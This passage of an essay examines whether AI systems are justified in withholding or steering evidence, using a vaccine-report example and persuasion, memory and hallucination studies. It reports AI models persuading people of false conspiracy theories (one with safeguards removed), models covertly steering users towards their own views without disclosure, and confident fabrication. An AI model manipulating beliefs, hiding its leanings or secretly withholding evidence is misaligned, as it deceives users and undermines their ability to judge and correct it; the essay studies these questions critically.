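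The twenty-one-fold difference between the open and hidden effects can't be attributed to openness alone, because the open conversation was also longer and stayed on the subject, and the researchers measured its effect immediately. A smaller test in the same project is closer to the vaccine case. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave some of them a balanced account and others a more favourable one. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, about half as much as the open conversation on basic income, and some of the effect remained three weeks later. A parent who asks an AI about a vaccine has likewise already raised the subject, so the AI can give a slanted answer without waiting for the subject to come up.

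People can also disagree about a policy like basic income without anyone having made a factual error. The experiment measured how far views moved, not whether they became more accurate. None of these trials compared openly explaining a factual mistake with secretly withholding information to correct the same mistake, and a defender of paternalism needs that comparison.

In the vaccine example, the parent who badly misread the report of the sick children ended up with a credence of 0.20 that the vaccine was safe. An explanation had to raise that by 33 points, to 0.53, to do as well as withholding the report. The first study in the 2024 experiment moved people by about 17 points. As a rough estimate, a change of that size would leave the parent at 0.37, so withholding the report would still produce the more accurate belief.

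This estimate may be too pessimistic, because the conspiracy believers had already made up their minds and could defend their theories, while the parent would read the explanation alongside a report they were seeing for the first time. But it does show that open correction can work well on average and still leave someone who misreads the evidence badly enough with a less accurate belief than if the evidence had been withheld. The argument for openness must then rest partly on the parent's right to see what they asked for, and on the possibility that they will hear about the sick children from somebody else.

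### People who don't want correction

Everyone in these trials had agreed to take part in research, usually for money, and some knew that the AI would try to change their minds. Nobody had told the AI not to argue with them, so the results don't show how people respond to correction after refusing it. People who had refused might find the facts as convincing as anyone else does, or they might resent the AI so much that they trust it less about everything. In their 2024 paper, Costello, Pennycook and Rand thought it unlikely that many entrenched believers would choose to talk to such a chatbot.

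*A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* (Wardle, Brown and Scales, 2026) draws on a close reading of transcripts from the experiment, looking at conversations with people who were not convinced. Some thought the AI was naive. One called it "an AI model that can't distinguish nuance", and another complained that it saw everything as "sunshine and rainbows". Others were angry, including one who wrote, "I'm sick of talking to a pile of wires and electrical impulses." Wardle and colleagues worry that such conversations may strengthen some people's beliefs, and that comparing average ratings before and after hides this.

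Their criticism is fair, though the transcripts don't prove that the conversation strengthened anyone's belief. Wardle and colleagues accept that researchers still dispute how often corrections backfire. The averages also fell even with angry participants included. The criticism is a stronger objection to any plan to correct people who have refused, since that group would probably include many more angry people.

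People may also hold on to some beliefs for reasons that better facts can't address. Oktar, quoted by Nautilus, points out that a belief can tie someone to their family, religion or political group, so that giving it up means a personal loss. That person might refuse to hear a correction because they expect it to persuade them. An AI that changed their mind could improve their beliefs and still leave them to deal with the consequences alone.

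Anyone who wants to override refusals therefore can't rely on the success rates from these trials. Researchers could collect better evidence by recruiting people who agree in advance that the AI may sometimes ignore a request not to correct them, though this would still exclude anyone who wouldn't agree. Testing overriding such requests on people who hadn't consented would repeat a mistake that Wardle and colleagues describe, in which researchers used chatbots to persuade members of an online debating forum without their permission.

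### The same methods spread false beliefs

If arguments change minds because they contain relevant facts, one might hope that they work better for true claims than for false ones. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this on 3,996 Americans in four studies, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each participant chose a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers instructed an AI to argue for or against it. When the chosen theories were checked, 91% were rated false.

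The first study used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, and the second used the standard version. In the third, the researchers told the standard version to use only accurate and truthful arguments.

| Model | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Fall in belief when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | 13.6 points | 12.1 points |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 points | 12.9 points |
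| Standard GPT-4o, accurate arguments only | 4.6 points | 11.0 points |

Without the instruction to be accurate, the AI spread false beliefs about as effectively as it corrected them. In the first study, people rated its arguments for the theories as stronger than its arguments against them, and their trust in AI rose more after hearing the arguments in favour. But arguments against the theories were more likely to produce very large changes of mind, moving 16% of people by at least 40 points, compared with 7% for arguments in favour. In the fourth study, they also had a much larger effect on what people said they would post online.

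Telling the AI to be accurate helped a great deal, partly because it then failed to argue for the theory at all in about 15% of conversations. But it could still mislead people by choosing true statements that supported a false conclusion and leaving out context. A well-meaning paternalist would use an uncomfortably similar method to lead people to the truth. The fourth study showed that developers can build in more resistance. When the researchers told GPT-5.2 to promote the theories, it mostly argued against them and lowered belief by 14 points, while Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised it by between 16 and 23 points.

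So a method's effectiveness at changing beliefs can't justify using it. Suppose an AI argues for whatever it thinks is true, and that a point of movement away from the truth does as much harm as a point towards it does good. With the figures for GPT-4o without safeguards, the AI makes people more accurate on average only if it is right more than 53% of the time, because 13.6/(13.6 + 12.1) = 0.53. With the figures for accurate arguments, the threshold falls to 29%, but that is too low for an AI that is sincerely mistaken. The instruction to be accurate worked because the model could often tell that the theories were false, and an AI can't filter out a falsehood that it mistakes for a fact.

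An AI can also make its mistakes easier to undo by correcting people openly. After the conversations that promoted a theory, the researchers told participants that the AI had misled them, and a second AI conversation rebutted the false claims. In the first study, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. But this correction relied on a record of what the AI had said and on someone knowing which parts were false. If an AI wrongly tells a parent that a report about a vaccine is misleading, the parent can show that claim to a doctor, which isn't possible if the AI silently leaves the report out for the same mistaken reason.

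## Whether an AI knows enough to interfere

Suppose the parent who asked for everything about the vaccine had no claim to decide for themselves, and only the accuracy of their beliefs mattered. An AI that wanted to leave out the report of the sick children would still need to know that the report is misleading, that this parent will misread it, and that omitting it won't leave them wrong about something else. Knowledge of vaccines would establish only the first of these.

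### What expertise leaves out

Goldman thought that anyone who controls other people's evidence should be an expert. Croce argues that expertise is neither sufficient nor necessary. In one of his examples, Joseph, a young mathematician, is working on Hilbert's third problem. Max Dehn solved it in 1900, so Joseph could look up the solution, but he wants to understand the problem by treating it as unsolved. His supervisor, a brilliant mathematician, stops at his desk and tells him the solution before he can say a word. She is trying to help, but she never considers whether he would learn more if she left him alone.

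In another example, Emma works in recruitment with Frank and notices that he has become biased against women. She asks him to pick the best 40 of 200 applicants from anonymous CVs, and tells him who the applicants are once he has chosen. Emma is no more expert than Frank, but she knows about his bias and how to keep it out of the decision. Croce thinks this knowledge is enough to justify her interfering.

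He concludes that a good interferer has to meet three conditions. They must be better placed than the other person to judge the matter, which may mean only that they lack a particular bias. Their decision to interfere must come from competent judgement and not luck. A doctor who passes on good news from test results that were swapped with another patient's isn't justified, even if the patient's own results happen to be the same. They also need abilities that have more to do with teaching than with research, such as noticing what someone needs, judging what they can use, and helping them work things out for themselves.

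In a variation on Emma's story, she knows that Frank is suspicious of his colleagues and that the anonymous CVs will undermine his trust in her, but she uses them anyway. In this case, Croce thinks she is not justified, even though the shortlist would be just as good.

An AI could know more mathematics than Professor Solved and still have the same fault. In the *HumanAgencyBench* tests, models typically gave students the answer when they asked only for guidance. The fault may not be permanent, and it may not matter much whether an AI can literally have virtues. Croce allows that institutions can have them if the people who design their procedures pay attention to those they serve, and one could judge an AI's developer in the same way. But he adds that interference becomes harder to justify as it affects more people. Emma had to understand one colleague, while a developer who writes a rule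 about vaccine reports has to be right about everyone it affects, and the AI that applies the rule may know nothing about a parent except one message and the two stories they mentioned.

### What Mustard didn't know

Joshi uses a murder mystery to show how a well-informed helper can still do damage. Mustard knows that Wadsworth killed Green. Wadsworth's fingerprints were on the weapon, he had no alibi, and Green was about to tell the police about his insurance fraud. Some evidence also points to Scarlett. She had been through a bitter divorce from Green, and a witness saw her leaving the mansion that evening. Peacock already knows about the divorce, and Mustard thinks she gives it too much weight. So he tells her everything that points to Wadsworth and leaves out the sighting of Scarlett. Peacock correctly concludes that Wadsworth did it.

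But Peacock knows two things that Mustard doesn't. Scarlett works for a big insurance company, and she has gambling debts due soon. If Peacock had also heard about the sighting, she would have realised that Scarlett was in on the fraud. Joshi calls this an *epistemic spillover*, where managing someone's evidence on one question unintentionally affects what they believe about another. Mustard was right about the murder and may even have been right about Peacock's prejudice. He went wrong because he didn't know what else she knew. To interfere safely, a helper needs to understand the other person's total evidence as well as the subject.

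Joshi gives two reasons to think that good spillovers won't cancel out the bad ones. First, people are fairly good at seeing what most evidence shows (wet streets suggest rain), so taking evidence away will usually make them less accurate. Second, the person who withholds evidence is partly responsible for what follows. If the police convict an innocent woman because Peacock had no reason to mention Scarlett's part in the fraud, Mustard shares the blame, and Peacock's being right about Wadsworth does little to lessen it.

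The first reason seems weaker for closely related questions. A parent who misreads the report of the sick children will probably also draw the wrong conclusion from it about the next vaccine's safety, so withholding it could protect several beliefs at once. Joshi accepts something similar when an expert can predict that the effects will stay within their own field. Withholding is harder to justify when it affects more distant questions, where the expert doesn't know the subject and the other person may reason well.

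Ahlstrom-Vij suggested that a full account of drug risks might confuse school students so much that they would form truer beliefs if teachers simply told them that all drugs are bad. Simpson wonders how many people think alcohol and prescription painkillers are safe because lessons like this taught them to worry about marijuana. He doesn't offer data, but the mechanism is plausible. A student who hears a simple rule about "drugs" will apply it to whatever they think of as a drug, and the teacher may not know what that includes.

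Joshi warns that experts who try to predict spillovers outside their own field end up making claims they aren't qualified to make, as the chemist Linus Pauling did when he promoted vitamin C as a treatment for cancer. An AI with a broad knowledge of medicine, statistics and economics is less likely than a human expert to have this problem. It could have told Mustard a good deal about insurance fraud, but it couldn't have told him that Peacock knew about Scarlett's debts.

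Human persuaders are often bad at guessing what other people think. Joshi cites research in which American partisans thought members of the other party held more extreme views than they did. People who worked hardest to persuade others were more prone to this mistake. The people most eager to interfere may therefore not be the best informed, though this doesn't show that AI systems would make the same mistake.

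### What a spillover costs

The vaccine example shows how much difference a spillover can make. One can score a belief by its squared error, the square of the difference between a person's credence and the truth, where a true claim counts as 1. P, the claim that the vaccine is safe, is true. The parent who misreads E2, the report of the sick children, ends up with a credence of 0.20 in P, for an error of 0.64. Withholding E2 leaves the parent's credence at 0.80, for an error of 0.04.

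Now suppose the report names a nursery that several of the children attend. This parent's own child goes there too, and has refused food since breakfast. Let Q be the claim that an infection is going round the nursery, and suppose Q is also true. The parent starts with a credence of 0.25 in Q, or odds of 1 to 3. The report favours Q by 6 to 1, so reading it would raise the odds to 6 to 3, a credence of 0.67. If the AI withholds the report, the parent stays at 0.25, which adds 0.45 to their error on Q.

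| What the parent receives | Error on P | Error on Q | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2 withheld | 0.04 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| E2 without a note | 0.64 | 0.11 | 0.75 |
| E2 with a weak note | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.56 |

One spillover cancels three-quarters of the parent's gain from not seeing the report, and a second of the same size would turn the gain into a loss. Even the weak note, which did much worse than withholding the report when only P counted, now does slightly better.

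These scores assume that P and Q are true, but the answerer can't be certain of that. A fairer measure is the expected error given the credence the evidence supports, which is 0.67 for each claim. Withholding lowers the expected error on P by 0.20 but raises it on Q by 0.17, so this one spillover cancels most of the gain. Without the spillover, disclosure did as well as withholding only if a note brought the parent's reading of E2 down from 16:1 to 3.5:1. With it, the note only has to bring the reading down to about 13:1.

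The answerer may also be unsure whether the parent will misread the report. If there is a 50% chance that the parent will read it correctly, the expected gain on P falls to 0.09, and a slightly greater than 50% chance of a spillover like this one is enough to cancel that gain.

Counting both beliefs equally is a simplification. A defender of withholding could say that a belief about vaccines matters more than one about a stomach bug, though a parent with a sick child might disagree. The calculation also omits a benefit of disclosure, which is that a parent who connected the children's illness to an infection at the nursery would have less reason to blame the vaccine. The AI can't estimate any of this unless it knows which nursery the child goes to.

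Emma's method is less risky because she gives Frank the missing information as soon as he has made his choice. If the names would have told him something else worth knowing, he learns it only a little later. Similarly, Joshi points out that jurors can look into whatever they like after the trial, and that what they believe about the defendant's character matters far less than reaching the right verdict. An AI that never mentions the report doesn't give the parent a later chance to learn what it says.

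Joshi prefers a method that Endre Begby calls evidential preemption, in which an expert warns people about misleading evidence and tells them that researchers have already accounted for it. For the parent, this would be much like the note. They might still misread the report, but they would know about the nursery.

### More evidence or more time

Even an AI that knew everything the parent believed might not know what they needed next. Simpson draws on the philosopher Jane Friedman, who argues that gathering new information competes for time with thinking about the information one already has, though both can lead to knowledge. Someone who spends half an hour reading a sixth study on vaccines could instead have worked out why the first five disagree, or made sure they would remember them.

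Which of these is better often depends partly on the person's temperament and state of mind, and Simpson thinks the person is usually the best judge of both. He compares a helper to a chess coach, who knows more about openings and endgames than the player and can see which of them needs work. But on a day when the player can't take in anything new, they may learn more by replaying old games, and the player is likely to notice this before the coach does.

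Controlling information affects this balance whether or not the helper means it to. Showing someone a report pushes them to start a new line of inquiry, and removing one pushes them to stop. An AI that always adds one more relevant fact is deciding how the parent should spend the evening, just as much as an AI that leaves the fact out. A person can also have good reason to care about a subject without having to study it now. Simpson, for example, grants that people should perhaps learn about Covid-19, but it would be absurd to conclude that they should put it ahead of everything else they might think about.

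Simpson claims only that help generally works better when the helper consults the person. His argument doesn't show that helping people without asking them always fails, and he accepts that a helper can sometimes learn about a person's interests and temperament in other ways. He also points out that, in practice, experts can't give individual attention to everyone on the internet.

That difficulty has become much smaller, because an AI already talks to its users one at a time. But talking to people individually makes it easier to ask them what they want, as well as to steer them. An AI can tell the parent, "There's one more report, and it's easy to misread. Do you want to go through it now or leave it for tomorrow?" An AI in the middle of a conversation therefore has much less excuse for guessing what someone needs than a health authority that addresses millions of people at once.

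### An assistant that remembers

Mustard might have avoided his mistake if he had spent a year talking to Peacock every day, so an AI with a long memory of a user could seem to escape these objections. It might know the name of the nursery, remember how the parent reacted to earlier statistics, and notice that the parent reads badly when tired.

The best direct evidence on whether an AI can tell what a person knows is Watanabe and Ishimaru's *Can AI Guess What You Know?* (2026), which used 27,188 Slack messages that 43 people at one company had written over more than seven years. Seven AI models estimated how well individuals knew particular skills and topics, and 27 of those people then rated themselves from 0 to 100. The models' estimates differed from the self-ratings by 21 to 33 points on average. Guessing 50 every time would be off by 25 points on average if the self-ratings were spread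 evenly across the scale.

The models did poorly on people who had written very little, but the best model's errors were about as large for people with thousands of messages as for people with hundreds. Watanabe and Ishimaru suggest that much of what people write at work is small talk or arranging meetings, and that they know many things they never mention. Newer systems might do better, since all seven models were available by October 2025, and some of the apparent errors may not be errors, since people don't always judge their own knowledge well. But the task was also easier than Mustard's, because the models only had to estimate how familiar someone was with a topic. Predicting a spillover requires knowing which particular facts a person has and how those facts fit together.

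An AI's memory of a user can also go out of date without the user saying so. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who tells an assistant that they cycle to work, and months later mentions breaking a leg. The user never says that they have stopped cycling, but an assistant planning their commute should work it out. Across 400 situations of this kind, the best existing model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave a suitable response 55.2% of the time.

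The detailed results give more reason for caution about interfering than the average does. In the simpler situations, where the new remark concerned the same fact as the old one, Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised the change 92% of the time when the question asked about it directly. When the question took the old fact for granted, the model objected only 30% of the time, and only 14% when the change was indirect, as with the broken leg. Chao and colleagues built an experimental memory system that checks older memories whenever something new comes in. It raised a much weaker model's overall score from 8.7% to 68%. Engineers therefore seem able to reduce the problem, and models released since early 2026 may already handle it better.

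An outdated memory could defeat the purpose of withholding the report from the parent. Suppose that in March the parent cited two stories as proof of harm, and in May they mentioned that a nurse had spent an hour going through the figures with them. An AI that remembers the stories but doesn't see what the nurse's help implies will hide the report from someone who can now read it correctly.

A long history can interfere with reasoning too. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested three models on question-answering conversations of up to 100 turns. Models that worked from the whole dialogue got about 60% of the early answers right but only about 10% after the twentieth turn, and accuracy fell this way even when the questions never became harder. In those easy conversations, the models were more than 80% accurate when they worked from a verified summary of where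 things stood. This suggests that an assistant should keep a short, checked record of a user instead of everything they have typed. The user is often the best person to check that record, and an AI that shows it to them and asks whether it is right is already doing much of what consulting them requires.

Better memory also reduces privacy. Watanabe and Ishimaru treated their logs as highly sensitive, replacing names with codes and limiting their evaluation to people who had consented. They still had to send parts of the logs to outside AI companies, which they acknowledge many organisations would not accept. They were only estimating skills. To predict how a parent would take a report about sick children, an AI would need to know about the child's health, the family's worries and perhaps the parent's state of mind that night.

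Some of this information is about other people and isn't the user's to give. To protect Peacock from a spillover, Mustard would have had to know that Scarlett had gambling debts. Most people's evidence includes a lot about their friends, relatives and colleagues, so an AI that tries to learn all of it will collect information about people who never agreed to talk to it. It would still miss recent evidence, such as what the parent heard from a neighbour that morning. Learning more would also add to the one-sided control over evidence that Harris calls epistemic domination.

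Suppose, though, that users accept the drawbacks and the technology works. The AI then knows which nursery the child attends, which figures the parent finds confusing and which stories worry them. It could use this to explain the report much better. Memory would help the AI judge more accurately when to withhold information, but it would also weaken the main reason for withholding it, which is that explanations fail.

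### Questions without a right answer

Before interfering, an AI also needs to know whether there is anything to correct. The quiz-writer who thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia has made a mistake, but someone who thinks governments should cancel student debt has not, or at least not one that an AI can look up. Pradhan and colleagues studied how current models handle questions like the one about student debt, using 220 questions on public policy, moral dilemmas, etiquette, software choices and how far to trust AI.

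Researchers made six models each choose a side, then asked them to argue for each side in turn. All six argued both sides at nearly full strength, whichever they had chosen. But the models' own choices began to show in their answers when a user passed on a question someone had asked them, mentioned which way they were leaning and wanted help thinking it through.

Two AI judges scored each reply from −4 to +4 according to how strongly it supported one side. If a model fully supports whichever side the user leans towards, its own side has a pull of 0 and the user's side 4. If it argues for its own side regardless, its side has a pull of 4 and the user's 0. On public policy, the models took very different approaches.

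| Model | Pull of the model's side | Pull of the user's side | Replies with no verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 1.52 | 1.41 | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 89% |
| Ministral 14B | 0.30 | 3.04 | 25% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.25 | 2.84 | 13% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.19 | 2.75 | 5% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 0.04 | 0.64 | 88% |

Three of the models mostly supported the user's existing view, two mostly declined to reach a conclusion, and Grok often argued for its own side. On student debt, for example, all of Grok's replies opened with "No", whichever way the user leaned. Since all six models could argue either side when asked, Pradhan and colleagues conclude that the differences come from training, not ability. Every model pushed its own side at least four times harder on moral questions than on public policy.

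One-sided criticism of the user's view was also much more common when the model disagreed (46% of replies, against 16% when it agreed). In 85% of all critical replies, the model didn't disclose that it had a view. Claude Sonnet 5 disclosed its view in 42% of its critical replies, Grok in 1% and Muse in none. Overall, models stated their views about twice as often when users presented the decision as their own, but still in only 15% of replies.

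The study bears on where correction should stop, but it doesn't measure factual accuracy, so it can't show that these models are bad at correcting mistakes. An AI allowed to steer people towards the truth would first have to decide which of their beliefs are false and which merely differ from its own. These results suggest that its leanings would affect what it says even where there is no truth to steer towards. Marchal and colleagues note that current models often confuse established fact, inference, opinion and speculation. The question of whether a vaccine is "safe enough" involves all four. An AI answering it could start by correcting a figure and go on to push its own view of what risks a parent should accept.

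A few of the questions look less open than the study assumes. One is whether an executive should use a competitor's confidential plans after secretly obtaining them, and most people would think it reasonable for a model to criticise someone leaning towards yes. The study also used AI judges, whose ratings nobody has yet compared with human ones. It tested only single exchanges, with one English wording for each kind of request. These problems don't explain why the same model so rarely mentions that it has a view.

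Disclosure may be easier than the current rates suggest. Pradhan and colleagues could inspect the internal workings of three models, and they trained simple classifiers on these to detect which side the model had chosen. On policy questions, one classifier identified Ministral's side with 88% accuracy, compared with a baseline of 53%, even though Ministral's replies almost always followed the user. Developers could in principle use a signal like this to tell users when a model disagrees with them. The researchers don't expect that to cancel the model's influence, but users would at least know to allow for it.

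### When the AI has the facts wrong

An AI that withholds the vaccine report has to be right that the vaccine is safe. On well-known questions, a good AI system is probably more reliable than most of the people who consult it. But *PhantomBench* (2026) describes it as well established that models invent information most often about rare subjects, and points out that people tend to rely on them there because they lack expertise themselves. This is a problem for paternalism, because the people least able to check an answer are often asking about the subjects on which the AI is most likely to be wrong.

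A cautious AI would not interfere when it was unsure. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested whether 17 models notice the limits of their knowledge, using programming questions that contained traps, such as software packages that don't exist. The models treated made-up packages in npm, a large collection of JavaScript code, as real on 94% of prompts, compared with 33% for made-up parts of Java. The largest models did better, at 87% and 15%. The models showed no sign of doubt in about two-thirds of all their fabrications. Stronger models hedged more often, which is encouraging, and questions designed to mislead are weak evidence of error rates in ordinary use. But the results show that a model's confidence isn't yet a safe guide to when it should overrule someone.

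Improvement may also have a limit. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) cites a proof by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala that, for certain kinds of facts, even a language model with well-calibrated confidence must sometimes make things up. The proof applies to what a model generates from its training, so a system that looks things up or declines to answer might avoid the problem.

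A doctor who wrongly thinks a report is misleading will misinform only their own patients. Suppose a million parents ask about the same report. If they consult 10,000 doctors, each with an independent 5% chance of misjudging it, about 50,000 parents will get bad advice, and most of the people they know will have heard something different. If they all consult one AI with a 2% chance of misjudging it, the expected number is only 20,000, but in practice either all of them will get bad advice or none will. If all of them do, no parent will have a neighbour who got a better answer.

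Asking a different AI helps less if both make the same mistakes. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) reports that, in code written in the programming language Rust, 55% of the nonexistent modules were invented by more than one model, compared with 25% of other fabrications. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes-or-no questions whose outcomes were known. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

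That comparison probably exaggerates the problem. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any bias, because they would always be wrong by the same amount. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that whether models agree "too much" depends on what one would expect from independent models and on which models and questions one includes. Spiro also used models that are now old, and found no clear sign that their biases had spread to the skilled forecasters on the website Metaculus, though the test was too small to detect a modest effect.

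Even a much weaker correlation would matter to someone looking for a second opinion. Suppose two AIs each misjudge 10% of reports like this one. If their errors were independent, the second AI would be wrong in 10% of the cases where the first was wrong. With a correlation of 0.4, about half of Spiro's figure, it would be wrong in 46% of those cases.

When an AI talks to many people, more of them also have a chance to catch a mistake it makes openly. Among a million parents, a few nurses or statisticians may notice an error in the explanation, and others may tell their doctor that their own child fell ill too. This is how people might discover a rare side effect, if the vaccine has one. If the AI withholds the report, parents aren't prompted to mention what they saw, so evidence that could correct the AI may never reach anyone who could use it.

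Marchal and colleagues propose that AI systems be required to meet an agreed standard of competence in each field, in tests supervised by experts, before widespread use. They also want systems to state the conditions under which a conclusion would no longer hold. An AI can tell the parent what would change its assessment of the vaccine, such as a larger excess of illness in a bigger group of children. But if it has hidden a report from the parent, it can't explain what would change its assessment of that report without revealing that the report exists.
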